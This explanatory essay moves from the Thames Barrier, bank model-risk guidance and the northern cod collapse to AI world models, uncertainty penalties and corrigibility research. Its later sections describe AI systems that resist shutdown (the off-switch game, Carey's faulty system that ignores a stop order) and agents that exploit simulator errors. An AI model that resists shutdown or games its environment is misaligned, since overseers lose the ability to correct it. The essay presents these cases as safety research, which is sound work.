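Raising the upstream walls reduces wear on the barrier because higher walls let more tides pass with the gates open. Engineers close the gates when a forecast tide would overtop the walls, and they want no more than 50 closures a year on average, to leave time for maintenance. At Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, the sea rose by about 1.4 millimetres a year relative to the land between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 millimetres a year after 1990. The review also planned for the fastest rise in the UK's 2018 climate projections, so the earlier deadlines probably reflect greater caution as well as new measurements.

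The 2012 plan favoured either upgrading the Thames Barrier or building a new one downstream at Long Reach. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* now lists seven options, four of which are very close in costs and benefits: upgrading the barrier, upgrading it and letting marshes store some of the flood water, or building a new barrier at either of two sites. The other three options include locks and a second set of gates, so that the barrier could stay shut for many ordinary high tides. They cost too much to justify on current projections, although the agency expects London to need a barrier of that kind by 2120.

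Keeping these options open costs money. The agency needs rights to the land for all of them until it chooses, and land in the estuary is in great demand. The marshes would be useful only if flood forecasts became more reliable, because the operators would have to know when to let the water in.

On 6 August 2026, the Environment Agency added a summary of the 15-year monitoring review to its *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023) page. That month the Financial Times reported that agency officials think the Thames Barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060. According to Rosanes, in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*, they blame faster wear from closing the gates more often than expected. Officials put the cost at £20 billion or more, compared with earlier public estimates of £6 billion to £9 billion. The IET's *Thames Barrier may need £20bn replacement decades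 earlier than predicted* gives a similar account.

If construction takes up to 30 years, as Rosanes reports, a replacement that has to work by 2060 needs a decision by 2030, and one for 2050 needed a decision in 2020. Deciding in 2040, as planned, would be too late in both cases. The planners considered this danger, since barrier closures are one of their ten indicators. But officials also doubt whether so many riverside landowners will raise the upstream walls in time, which no indicator can fix. The plan has already changed once in response to new evidence, but nobody will know for decades whether it changed soon enough.

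### Checking a bank's models

An institution that relies on many models also needs rules about who checks them and what staff may use them for. In April 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on such rules. Bankers knew it by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. It covered any method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into estimates.

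SR 11-7 named two sources of model risk. A model may contain errors, or a bank may use a sound model for a purpose it doesn't suit. For example, a formula fitted to loans to large companies may be useless for loans to restaurants. The guidance therefore told banks to keep an inventory of their models and record each one's purpose, assumptions and limitations. If a model was weak in some conditions, the bank could restrict its use, adjust its output cautiously or limit the positions that depended on it.

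People who had not built the model and did not stand to gain from its results were supposed to validate it. They examined its theory and data, monitored whether it still worked as intended, and compared its forecasts with what happened. The guidance called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with enough knowledge to find faults and enough authority to get them corrected.

Such checks failed at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when SR 11-7 had been in force for nearly a year. The bank's investment office introduced a new model of how much it might lose on a large portfolio of credit derivatives, and the measured risk fell by about half. The bank's inquiry found that a spreadsheet had divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made the market look less volatile than it was. Reviewers had approved the model in a hurry, while the traders were eager to use it.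 The portfolio lost about $6 billion.

US regulators replaced SR 11-7, their guidance on model risk management, on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance as SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), and the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued the same guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the new approach as risk-based. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that the regulators also withdrew a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring. According to the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), the regulators expect the new guidance to matter most for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

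Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* notes that the new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents but covers other AI models. Banks will have to decide for themselves how far the guidance's principles suit the excluded systems.

Independent validators can find a wrong formula or a model used outside its range, but they usually share the builders' training and data, so they can miss the same risks. No guidance can remove this limit. Before 2008, a validator who tested a mortgage model against American records since the Second World War would have found no nationwide fall in house prices like the one that followed.

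### The collapse of the northern cod

Cod off Newfoundland and Labrador once supported one of the world's largest fisheries. The catch peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968, most of it taken by foreign trawlers, and then fell steeply. Canada extended its fishing limits to 200 miles in 1977 and set out to rebuild the stock. Its target was to catch about a fifth of the fishable cod each year.

To set a quota, government scientists had to estimate how many cod there were. They worked backwards from catch records, using a method called virtual population analysis:

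1. Count how many fish of each age the boats caught in a year.
2. Assume a rate of natural death. The scientists assumed that about 18% of cod would die each year without fishing.
3. Take the number of fish still alive at the end of the year, and add back the catch and the natural deaths to find how many there were at the start.

Estimating a fish stock from catch records works well for fish born long ago, because few are still alive and the catches account for most of the rest. It works badly for the present stock, because nobody has counted the survivors. Suppose boats caught 30 million cod of one age in a year. The same catch could have come from stocks of very different sizes. If 80 million cod survived the year, there were about 131 million at the start, allowing for natural deaths, and the boats took 23% of them. If only 30 million survived, there were about 70 million at the start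 and the boats took 43%.

The scientists used two kinds of evidence to estimate how many cod had survived. A research ship trawled at randomly chosen places each autumn, but its catches varied a lot from year to year. Commercial trawlers supplied far more data, and their catch per hour rose during the early 1980s. But the captains didn't fish at random. They were getting better at finding cod, and the remaining cod gathered in dense groups. If a stock shrinks by half and crowds into half the area, a captain who finds it will catch as much per hour as before.

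Inshore fishermen, who set traps near the coast and waited for the cod to arrive, saw their catches fall in the 1980s. In 1986 their association published a report in which three biologists argued that the government was overestimating the stock. Government scientists instead attributed the poor catches to cold water keeping the cod offshore. Both explanations fitted the inshore catches, and the fishermen saw only the cod that came to the coast. But the trawlers' figures were no more representative, and the scientists gave them great weight.

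In early 1989, with more years of data, the scientists concluded that the stock was much smaller than they had thought and that boats had been taking at least twice the intended share. Keeping to the target would have required cutting the quota from 266,000 tonnes to 125,000. Ministers feared for jobs in towns that had no other industry, so they set the quota at 235,000. They cut it to about 199,000 tonnes in 1990 and 190,000 in 1991. Each cut was modest, as Lindblom might have advised, but the stock was falling faster than the quotas.

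On 2 July 1992 the fisheries minister, John Crosbie, closed the fishery. He expected the moratorium to last two years. About 30,000 people lost their work, and the stock kept shrinking until 1995.

Biologists still disagree about how much of the collapse was due to fishing. Jeffrey Hutchings and Ransom Myers argued in 1994 that overfishing caused it, not the cold water. The latest government model attributes more of it to natural causes. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) estimates that natural mortality peaked at 2.5 between 1992 and 1994, a rate at which only about 8% of adult cod would survive a year even without fishing. Capelin, the small fish that cod eat, had collapsed in 1991. But the model has no direct data on how each cod died, so any catch that boats hid or threw overboard may appear in it as natural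 death. Fishing mortality also exceeded natural mortality for most of the three decades before the collapse, which would have left the stock less able to survive a few bad years.

The moratorium lasted 32 years, until Canada reopened the commercial fishery in 2024. Scientists had changed their model and lowered the stock size below which they consider the cod to be in danger. According to SeafoodSource's *Canada increases Northern cod quota by 55 percent*, the quota rose from 18,000 tonnes in 2024 to 38,000 in 2025 and 59,000 in 2026. Fisheries and Oceans Canada estimates the spawning stock at 542,000 tonnes at the start of 2026, with a range of 423,000 to 696,000. That is 2.3 times the danger limit, and the scientists see a 70% chance that the stock is in the "healthy zone".

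The danger limit still depends on an estimate of how large the stock would be at its most productive, and scientists have lowered that estimate. They acknowledge in their report that the stock's status has therefore improved more with each assessment than the amount of fish alone would justify.

The evidence conflicts again. Scientists tag cod and use the tags that fishermen send back to estimate what share of the stock boats are catching. Catches have risen since the fishery reopened but tag returns have not, so the tags imply lighter fishing than the survey and catch records do. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2025* (2025) found that its model had been underestimating the spawning stock, the opposite of the mistake in the 1980s. For 2026 the scientists left out all tag data since 2020, which made the estimates stable. That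 was the right decision if fishermen have stopped returning tags, but if the cause is a change in where the cod live, the survey may be misleading too. The scientists call the omission temporary and say they still have to find the cause of the conflict.

They also projected the stock to 2029 for several levels of catch. If boats take about 64,000 tonnes a year, the probability of a decline is 44% and the probability of falling below the danger limit is 5%. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *2026-27 2J3KL Northern cod fishery management approach* allows 59,000 tonnes, but that covers only the commercial fishery, and nobody directly measures the recreational catch. The projections don't allow for the chance that capelin will depart from their recent average, so the real risk is probably higher. The conservation group Oceans North (2026) objected to the increase and pointed out that the government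 had just opened the recreational fishery seven days a week.

### Adaptive management in practice

In the 1970s the ecologists C. S. Holling and Carl Walters developed adaptive management, a method for managing poorly understood fish stocks and rivers. Managers write down rival models, choose an action partly for what they will learn from it, monitor the result and revise their beliefs. In the "active" version they deliberately try different policies in different places, while in the "passive" version they follow the best current model and learn what they can.

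Australia tried the active version on its North West Shelf in the 1980s. Valuable fish had declined as foreign trawlers worked the area, and scientists had several explanations. One was that the trawls had destroyed the sponges and other seabed life in which the fish sheltered. Managers closed some areas to trawling and left others open. Fish and seabed life recovered where trawling stopped and kept declining where it continued, so the government allowed more fishing with traps, which damage the seabed less.

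Since 1995 the US Fish and Wildlife Service has used a passive form of adaptive management to set the rules for duck hunting. It began with four models of the mallard population, which differed on whether hunting adds to natural deaths or replaces some of them, and on how strongly crowding reduces breeding. Each year the service compares each model's prediction with the actual count and uses Bayes' rule to update the weight it gives each model. The method suits duck hunting because the service makes the same decision every year and already counts the birds.

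Such cases are rare. In 1997 Walters reported that he had taken part in 25 attempts to plan adaptive management of rivers and coasts. Only seven led to large experiments, and he considered only two of those well designed. In 2013 Martin Westgate, Gene Likens and David Lindenmayer searched the scientific literature and found 1,336 articles, of which 61 were presented as reports of adaptive management in action. These covered 54 projects, of which 13 had published monitoring data.

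These reviews mostly show that people seldom carry out the method. They don't show how well it works when people do, and too few proper experiments have compared it with ordinary management. The successes also come from favourable cases, where managers could divide an area into parts or repeat a decision every year, whereas London can't build several flood barriers to compare them.

Walters reviewed more than a hundred cases in 2007 and blamed a shortage of money for monitoring, decision makers unwilling to admit uncertainty, and a lack of people willing to lead the work. An experiment can also impose a certain and immediate loss on some people, such as crews whose fishing ground is closed, for knowledge that may help others years later. Monitoring is also easy to cut because nothing visible happens in the year it stops. Even for northern cod, the current assessment has no trawl survey for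 2021 or 2022, and the 2025 survey was incomplete.

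## AI systems that plan with learned world models

Managers who learn by testing policies on a real fishery may ruin it. An AI system can instead make many of its mistakes inside a world model, its internal representation of how the environment responds to actions. Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that researchers use the term loosely, for everything from video generators to learned simulators. To plan, an agent needs a model that predicts what each possible action would lead to.

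### Predicting and searching

The agent records its actions and what it observed before and after each one. A training program then adjusts a neural network to reduce its errors in predicting each next observation from the earlier ones and the action. Some networks predict the observation itself, such as the next camera image. Others compress observations into a short list of numbers, called a latent state, and predict how those numbers change. A network can also learn how things usually move from videos with no record of anyone's actions, but such videos are weaker evidence about what a particular action would change.

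Suppose a heating controller has learned that an hour of heating warms a room by 2°C and an hour without it cools the room by 1°C. The room is at 18°C and must be at least 20°C in three hours. Heating costs 10p in each of the first two hours and 30p in the third. The controller uses its model to predict the result of each of the eight possible plans. Heating for only one hour leaves the room at 18°C. Heating for only the first two hours leaves it at 21°C and costs 20p, while every other plan that works costs at least 40p. The controller turns the heating on, measures the temperature an hour later and plans again.

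A 24-hour plan with one on-or-off choice each hour has about 17 million versions, so planners usually test a sample of them. Jeen's controller for simulated buildings, for example, compares many sequences of actions to find one that keeps emissions low. An agent can also practise inside its world model until it has a good policy, then act without searching.

### Models hidden in competent agents

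Many successful agents have no explicit world model and learn a policy directly from experience. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that a sufficiently competent agent has learned a model anyway, because somebody could work it out from the agent's choices. They make three main assumptions:

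- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. It can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of moving between them never change.
- A goal is a series of steps, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several such series. Its depth, *n*, is the number of steps in the longest series.
- The agent's choices involve no randomness. For every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible agent's.

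In the proof, the agent faces a series of choices. Suppose a robot's gripper picks up a cup 80% of the time, and a questioner wants to discover this figure. She gives the robot a goal that it can meet either by pressing a red button and then picking up the cup at most *k* times in ten attempts, or by pressing a blue button and then picking it up more than *k* times. When *k* is 7, blue is better, with a 68% chance of success. When *k* is 8, red is better, with a 62% chance. The best robot therefore switches from blue to red at eight out of ten, which reveals the 80%. A robot with a δ of 0.3 would switch at the same point, because pressing the wrong button when *k* is 7 or 8 would reduce its chance of success by more than 30%.

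If *p* is the true probability of a transition and *p̂* is the questioner's estimate, the theorem guarantees that

|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ √(2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

For the gripper, with a δ of 0.2, the estimate is within 6.3 percentage points at a depth of 101 and within 3.2 points at a depth of 401. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If an accident has a probability of 0.1%, the error at a depth of 101 can reach 0.5 points, five times the probability. An agent can therefore meet the standard without having learned that the accident is possible.

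An agent that pursues only immediate, one-step goals does not need a world model. It has to know which action is most likely to work, but an observer may not be able to infer from its choices how likely that action is to work.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random experience, then estimated every transition probability from the agents' choices. The average error fell from 0.171 for the least experienced agents and shallowest goals to 0.031 for the most experienced agents and deep goals. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's third assumption. However, these agents had explicit world models and planned with them, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model already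 known to exist. The claim that agents without an explicit model also have a world model depends on the proof.

The theorem shows that the agent's policy contains the information in a world model, but it doesn't show that the agent uses that information to plan. Richens and colleagues also describe a variant in which an agent acts competently by the standards of its own model. The same questions then recover that model, even if it is false.

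*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random, provided δ is below a half. If δ were a half, an agent could press each button half the time and reveal nothing. For agents that don't choose at random, the paper also shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough, and that the error then shrinks faster as depth increases.

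His extension to agents that can't see the whole state is odder, as he points out, because it covers even an agent in total darkness, to which every state looks the same. The goals in the proof refer to the hidden states and have no time limit, so after its first action this agent can do no better than wander at random, and it may achieve a goal without knowing it. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, the agent in the dark could be optimal while knowing nothing about its world. The result might also fail if the agent were penalized for slowness. It is therefore still unclear what an agent with ordinary, imperfect senses has to learn.

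### The good regulator theorem

An older theorem seems to reach the same conclusion from much weaker assumptions. A regulator is anything that controls a system, as a thermostat controls a room's temperature. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) considered the simplest of the most successful regulators. Success here means making the outcomes as predictable as possible, which is to say giving them the lowest possible entropy (*The Algorithmic Regulator*, 2025). According to the theorem, these regulators respond to each state of the system in one fixed way.

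If a regulator sometimes responds differently to the same state and gets different outcomes, it could make the outcomes more predictable by sticking to one response to that state. If the outcomes are the same, varying the response adds needless complexity. Conant and Ashby call the resulting map from states to responses a model of the system.

This is a very weak sense of "model". Richens and colleagues point out that the map can be constant, so a heater that is always on could qualify. Predictable outcomes also need not be good: a room that stays at exactly 5°C has a predictable temperature. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) add that the proof doesn't establish what the original paper's title claims, because it covers only regulators that aren't unnecessarily complex.

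Virgo and colleagues prove a replacement theorem that covers every good regulator in their framework. They count a thermostat as good if the thermostat and room have some set of combined states, all within the desired range, that they never leave once they enter it. An observer can then treat each internal state of the thermostat as a belief about what state the room might be in, and these beliefs change consistently as sensor readings arrive. But the beliefs may be trivial, and another observer could attribute different ones to the same thermostat. The theorem by Richens and colleagues applies only to agents that meet much stricter requirements, but it recovers actual probabilities that somebody can check.

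### Good predictions from a bad map

A network can predict well without having learned a coherent map of its world. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The networks almost always proposed legal turns, but they often treated two routes to the same junction differently, even though both should allow the same next turns. When the researchers reconstructed a street map from one network's routes, it contained streets that don't exist, including some that passed over other streets. Closing 1% of the streets cut the network's accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%.

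Vafa and other colleagues ran a similar test with planets in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a network to predict orbits in simulated solar systems, which it did very accurately. They then trained it further to output the forces on the planets, and searched for a formula that matched its answers. The formula did not resemble Newton's law of gravity, and it changed from one sample of solar systems to another. Orbits can be described accurately without knowing the forces, as Kepler showed decades before Newton explained the planets' motion. But a planner would need the forces to predict what would happen if a spacecraft fired its engines.

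*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical example of a model that works only for an agent's usual routine. A hidden switch is either 0 or 1. One action resets it at random, another holds it in place, and the agent gets a noisy reading after each. The longer the agent holds the switch, the more readings it can combine, so a complete model has to track infinitely many degrees of confidence. If the agent's fixed routine never holds the switch more than twice before resetting it, a small, finite model predicts everything that happens perfectly, but that model can't predict what would happen if the agent held the switch ten times.

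These results are compatible with the theorem about competent agents, because the theorem applies only to agents that succeed at a wide range of goals, and the taxi network failed as soon as it had to take detours. An agent that performs well on its usual tasks may therefore have a poor model of everything else.

### The optimiser's curse

A planner that picks the plan with the highest estimated value tends to pick one whose value it has overestimated. Suppose it compares 100 plans that are all worth 0, and its estimate of each has an independent error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 2.5 on average, so the planner will overestimate its chosen plan by that much. The average overestimate is about 1.5 with 10 plans and 3.9 with 10,000, so a more thorough search makes the problem worse. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimiser's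 curse in 2006.

Searching is still worthwhile if some plans are better than others. If the true values and the estimation errors both have a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking of 100 plans has an estimated value of about 3.5 and a true value of about 1.8. Halving every estimate would correct this overestimate without changing which plan the planner chooses.

The agent can also choose the wrong plan when some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose it knows that one familiar plan is worth exactly 1. The other 100 plans are unfamiliar and worth 0, and its estimates of them have the same errors as before. At least one unfamiliar plan will almost certainly look better, so the agent will reject the familiar one.

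Errors also accumulate within each plan. If a model predicts 99% of steps correctly and its mistakes are independent, it gets every step right in about 90% of ten-step plans but only 37% of 100-step plans.

### Policies that exploit a simulator

An agent that practises in a learned simulator also searches, but through policies instead of plans, and it can find one that works only because the simulator is wrong. In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a network to simulate a video game in which monsters throw fireballs and the player survives by dodging them. Agents that practised in this simulation sometimes learned to move in a way that made fireballs vanish as they formed, which doesn't work in the real game.

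Ha and Schmidhuber could make such tricks less reliable by raising a setting called temperature, which made the simulation more random. They then tested each agent in the real game. The scores below are average survival times.

| Temperature | Score in the simulation | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.5 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.0 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.3 | 732 | 753 |

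An agent that moved at random scored about 210 in the real game, so the two agents with nearly perfect scores in simulation had learned nothing that helped them there. Adding randomness to the simulation helped until it made the simulation too hard to learn from. Finding the best setting required testing agents in the real game.

Jeen warns that learned simulators can be "pathologically incorrect" outside their training data. He studied agents that learn a model of which states they will reach later, then use it for new tasks without further practice. In a simulated maze, these agents predicted higher rewards as their training data became smaller and poorer, but the rewards they earned stayed low. In another test, he deleted every leftward move from the data and set two targets. An agent trained with the standard method overestimated the value of moves it had never seen and reached neither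 target.

### Penalising uncertainty

A common way to detect unreliable predictions is to train several networks on the same data, each from a different random start. They usually agree where there are plenty of data, and often disagree where there are few. The planner can then subtract a penalty from the predicted reward and choose by

*r* − λ*u*

where *r* is the predicted reward, *u* is a measure of uncertainty, such as the spread of the networks' predictions, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

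In the example with one familiar plan, *u* is 0 for that plan and 1 for each of the others. The second column shows how often the planner correctly chooses the familiar plan. The third shows the downside of caution when a new plan is truly worth 3.

| λ | Chooses the familiar plan when the rest are worth 0 | Ranks a new plan truly worth 3 below the familiar one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost never | 2% |
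| 1 | 10% | 16% |
| 2 | 87% | 50% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 84% |

Tianhe Yu, Garrett Thomas and colleagues used this kind of penalty in *MOPO* (2020), a method for agents that learn from a fixed set of records. They proved that if *u* is always at least as large as the model's error, the penalised score is a lower bound on the policy's actual reward. In practice they estimated *u* from an ensemble of networks, which doesn't guarantee that *u* is large enough.

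The tests used simulated robots, with scores scaled so that 0 is random behaviour and 100 is an expert's. With one set of records for a running robot, the method scored about 63, compared with 10 for a similar method without the penalty. With the same type of records for a hopping robot, it scored only 24, compared with 56 without the penalty. Scores varied a lot between runs, so neither comparison is precise, but the penalty clearly doesn't always help. Training several networks also multiplies the amount of computation needed.

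Jeen's remedy lowers the predicted value of actions missing from the data. With this change, his agent reached both targets in the maze without leftward moves. The cautious versions also did better overall on a standard set of benchmarks, and their advantage grew as the dataset shrank.

Disagreement between its networks can also show an agent where it has most to learn. Jeen's heating controller begins by deliberately visiting the conditions in which its networks' predictions are least certain. That is sensible in an office, where the risk is a slightly cold afternoon, but would be reckless in a chemical plant.

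### Shorter plans

An agent can also limit how far ahead it simulates, so that errors have less time to accumulate. In *When to Trust Your Model* (2019), Michael Janner and colleagues had their agent start each simulation from a situation it had really encountered and run it for a few steps, sometimes only one. On a task with a simulated four-legged robot, the agent needed about 300,000 steps of real experience to match what a leading method without a world model achieved in 3 million.

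Short simulations miss delayed consequences. If the heating controller simulated only the next hour, it would show no benefit from heating the room early, while electricity was cheap. To account for later consequences, Janner's agent adds a learned estimate of what happens after the simulation stops, but that estimate can be wrong too. The agent also has to keep gathering real experience, which may be expensive or dangerous.

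### Pessimism over many models

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), by Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, applies the worst-model rule from decision theory to an idealised learning agent. The agent selects world models in order of posterior probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability passes a threshold, β. It then chooses the policy whose lowest expected reward across these models is highest.

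For example, suppose three models have probabilities of 60%, 25% and 10%, and a few unlikely ones share the rest. A bold plan is worth 10 under the first two models and −50 under the third. A cautious plan is worth 4 under the first two and 3 under the third. If β is 80%, the agent considers only the first two models and chooses the bold plan. If β is 90%, it has to include the third and chooses the cautious plan.

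Cohen and Hutter prove that, with a high enough β, the agent is very unlikely ever to cause a kind of event that has never happened before, even if its designers haven't listed the events they fear. But such an agent might never try anything new, so it sometimes hands control to a mentor, which can be a human or another system known to be safe. The agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and it hands over control less and less often.

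The guarantee assumes that the true world is among the agent's models. If the big world hypothesis is right, no real agent can meet that condition. In a complicated world, comparing policies under every plausible model also takes far too much computation, so the result is more a standard for designers to aim at than a method they can use.

### When every model misses the same thing

All these methods of using several models work only if at least one model predicts the danger. Suppose a company trains five networks to predict a car's braking distance, using records from dry roads and no measurement of ice. At 80 kilometres an hour, all five predict about 36 metres. On ice the car might need 250 metres. The predictions are almost identical, so *u* is close to zero and the penalty has almost no effect. Taking the worst of the five predictions would hardly help either.

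Networks trained from different random starts disagree only where the data allow different predictions. Here their inputs don't distinguish an icy road from a familiar dry one, so the networks agree even on ice. Climate models that all left out the chemistry of polar clouds would also have agreed that there was no ozone hole. Adding fifty more networks with the same inputs and records would make the agreement look more impressive, but it wouldn't be better evidence. The engineers could find the error by comparing predicted braking distances with real ones, but only if somebody thought to test the car on ice.

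## AI systems that allow for being wrong about goals, facts and surroundings

A driver can see ice on the road that none of the five braking networks accounts for, but she can use that knowledge to protect the car only if its software lets her overrule it. Designers have looked for ways to give AI systems a reason to accept such corrections, and to make them allow for the possibility that they are wrong about facts or their own situation.

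### The off-switch game

An AI system with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that aims to do whatever is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. The robot can carry out an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait, giving the human a chance to switch it off.

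Suppose a robot is considering an action that has a 0.6 probability of being worth 10 to the human and a 0.4 probability of being worth −20. Going ahead has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, or −2, and switching itself off has a value of 0. If the human knows whether the action is good or bad, she will allow it only when it is good, so waiting for her decision has an expected value of 0.6 × 10, or 6. The robot therefore does best by waiting and not disabling its off switch.

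This result doesn't depend on the particular numbers. If *U* is the action's value, waiting is worth the average of max(*U*, 0), which is at least as high as both the average of *U* and 0. It is higher than both whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the human's decision to free information, which can't hurt someone who maximises expected utility. A power cut gives the robot no such information. If lightning had an even chance of switching it off regardless of the action's value, waiting would be worth −1.

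People also make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting is worth 6 − 14*e*, so the robot should wait if she is wrong less than about 43% of the time. A more confident robot tolerates fewer mistakes. If it is 95% sure that the action is good, going ahead is worth 8.5 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10.5*e*, so it should wait only if she is wrong less than about 10% of the time. A robot that was certain would never wait for anyone who might make a mistake.

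It is sometimes sensible for a robot not to let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's best choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that this choice depends on only five statistics.

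The human also needs to know enough to judge the action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that if she and the AI system have different information, the system may avoid being switched off even when she is perfectly rational. Suppose only the system can tell that today's action is good. A human who knows only that such actions are bad on average would veto it, so the system would score 10 by going ahead and 0 by asking.

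### When the true goal is missing

The robot's reason to wait also depends on the true goal being among the possibilities it considers. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what can happen when a programming error excludes that goal.

In Carey's example, a safe plan is worth 1 to the human. A risky plan is worth 2 or −50, depending on which of two equally likely sets of preferences she has. One system in ten has a sign error in its code and calculates the risky plan's value as either 2 or 54, so it chooses that plan whatever it believes about her preferences. If she orders it to shut down partway through, which is worth 0, it treats the order as a mistake because, by its calculation, neither set of preferences would give her a reason to stop it.

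A faulty system meets a human with the second set of preferences in 5% of cases. The loss of 50 in those cases lowers the average result by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so she would be better off without the system. The earlier theorem doesn't apply, because it assumes the robot has the right beliefs about what she wants. Bayes' rule can't move the system towards a possibility it has left out, as with the coin-tosser who considered only two false models.

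Programmers could instead hard-code the system to stop on command. The human can then get an average of at least 0.9 by ordering the safe plan and pressing the button if the system starts the risky one. But a faulty system would then have a reason to avoid situations in which she can press the button. A large reward for shutting down makes the system shut down even when working properly. A reward exactly equal to what it would have received by carrying on makes it indifferent between the two, but then any small advantage can determine what it does, such as being able to use the button's parts for something else.

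Another proposal has the system obey a person for a trial period, then act on its own only if it has predicted that person's orders accurately. Carey points out that this fails if the system can't tell two actions apart. If it records "stop" and "slow down" as the same action, it may predict the orders perfectly and still slow down whenever the person wants it to stop.

Carey recommends a small, separate shutdown module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that works even if the rest of the system is badly wrong. The rest of the system must also have no incentive to remove the module. He thinks such a design is feasible but doesn't provide one.

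Even if the true goal is on the list, watching people may not reveal it. Suppose an office robot gives equal probability to a woman wanting tea and wanting coffee. She has to boil the kettle for tea, but for coffee she is equally likely to use the kettle or a machine. If she boils the kettle, the probability that she wants tea rises only to two thirds, even if she never makes mistakes. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) calls this limit an "inference ceiling". The robot could avoid it by asking her what she wants.

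### Choosing from the best ordinary actions

Designers can also limit how hard a system pursues a goal that may be wrong. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces quantilisation, a method by Jessica Taylor, with the example of a program whose only goal is to make money on the stock market, even if it causes a crash. A quantiliser starts with a range of ordinary actions, such as the trades people usually make, and ranks them by how well they serve its stated goal. It then picks one at random from the top fraction *q*.

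Suppose there are a million equally likely trading plans. The most profitable one causes a crash that costs other people £1 billion, and the rest do no harm. A trader who picked a plan at random would cause £1,000 of harm on average. A program that maximised profit would always cause the crash. A quantiliser with a *q* of 1% picks at random from the 10,000 most profitable plans, so it causes the crash one time in 10,000 and does £100,000 of harm on average.

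That is 100 times the ordinary level, the most that a *q* of 1% allows. Picking from the best fraction *q* makes any one action at most 1/*q* times as likely as before, so it multiplies expected harm by at most 1/*q*, as long as no action counts as having negative harm. The designers don't need to know which actions are harmful or why, so this guarantee is unusually useful against dangers nobody has thought of.

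The same limit applies to benefits. If only one ordinary plan in a million would lead to a cure for a disease, this quantiliser would find it only one time in 10,000. The guarantee also offers little protection if ordinary actions are already dangerous, or become so when thousands of copies of a program take them on the same day. Repeated choices weaken it too. If a system makes three choices in a row, each from the best tenth, it can make a particular sequence of actions 1,000 times as likely. Designers can avoid this by ranking whole sequences, but there are far more of those to compare.

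### Rewarding "I don't know"

AI systems can also be wrong about facts. Language models, which are programs trained to predict text, can make plausible but false statements, called hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked one model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

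Some of these errors come from the first stage of training, when the model learns to imitate a large collection of text. The model can learn grammar from examples because grammar follows patterns, but no pattern lets it work out a birthday it has never seen. Kalai and colleagues apply the Good–Turing estimate from the insect trap to such facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has completed only this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

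This result assumes that the model is roughly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often things turn out to be true. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains on 70% of those days. She may still know very little, since giving the local average every day would also make her calibrated. Kalai and colleagues argue that the first stage of training tends to produce calibrated models and that later training can make them less so. They reprint a chart in which GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before the later training and less closely afterwards.

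Hallucinations aren't inevitable, because a system can abstain. A program with a small database and a calculator could answer the questions those cover and reply "I don't know" to everything else. But the tests companies use to compare their models discourage abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine marked every answer as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know", so even a wild guess would score better on average than abstaining.

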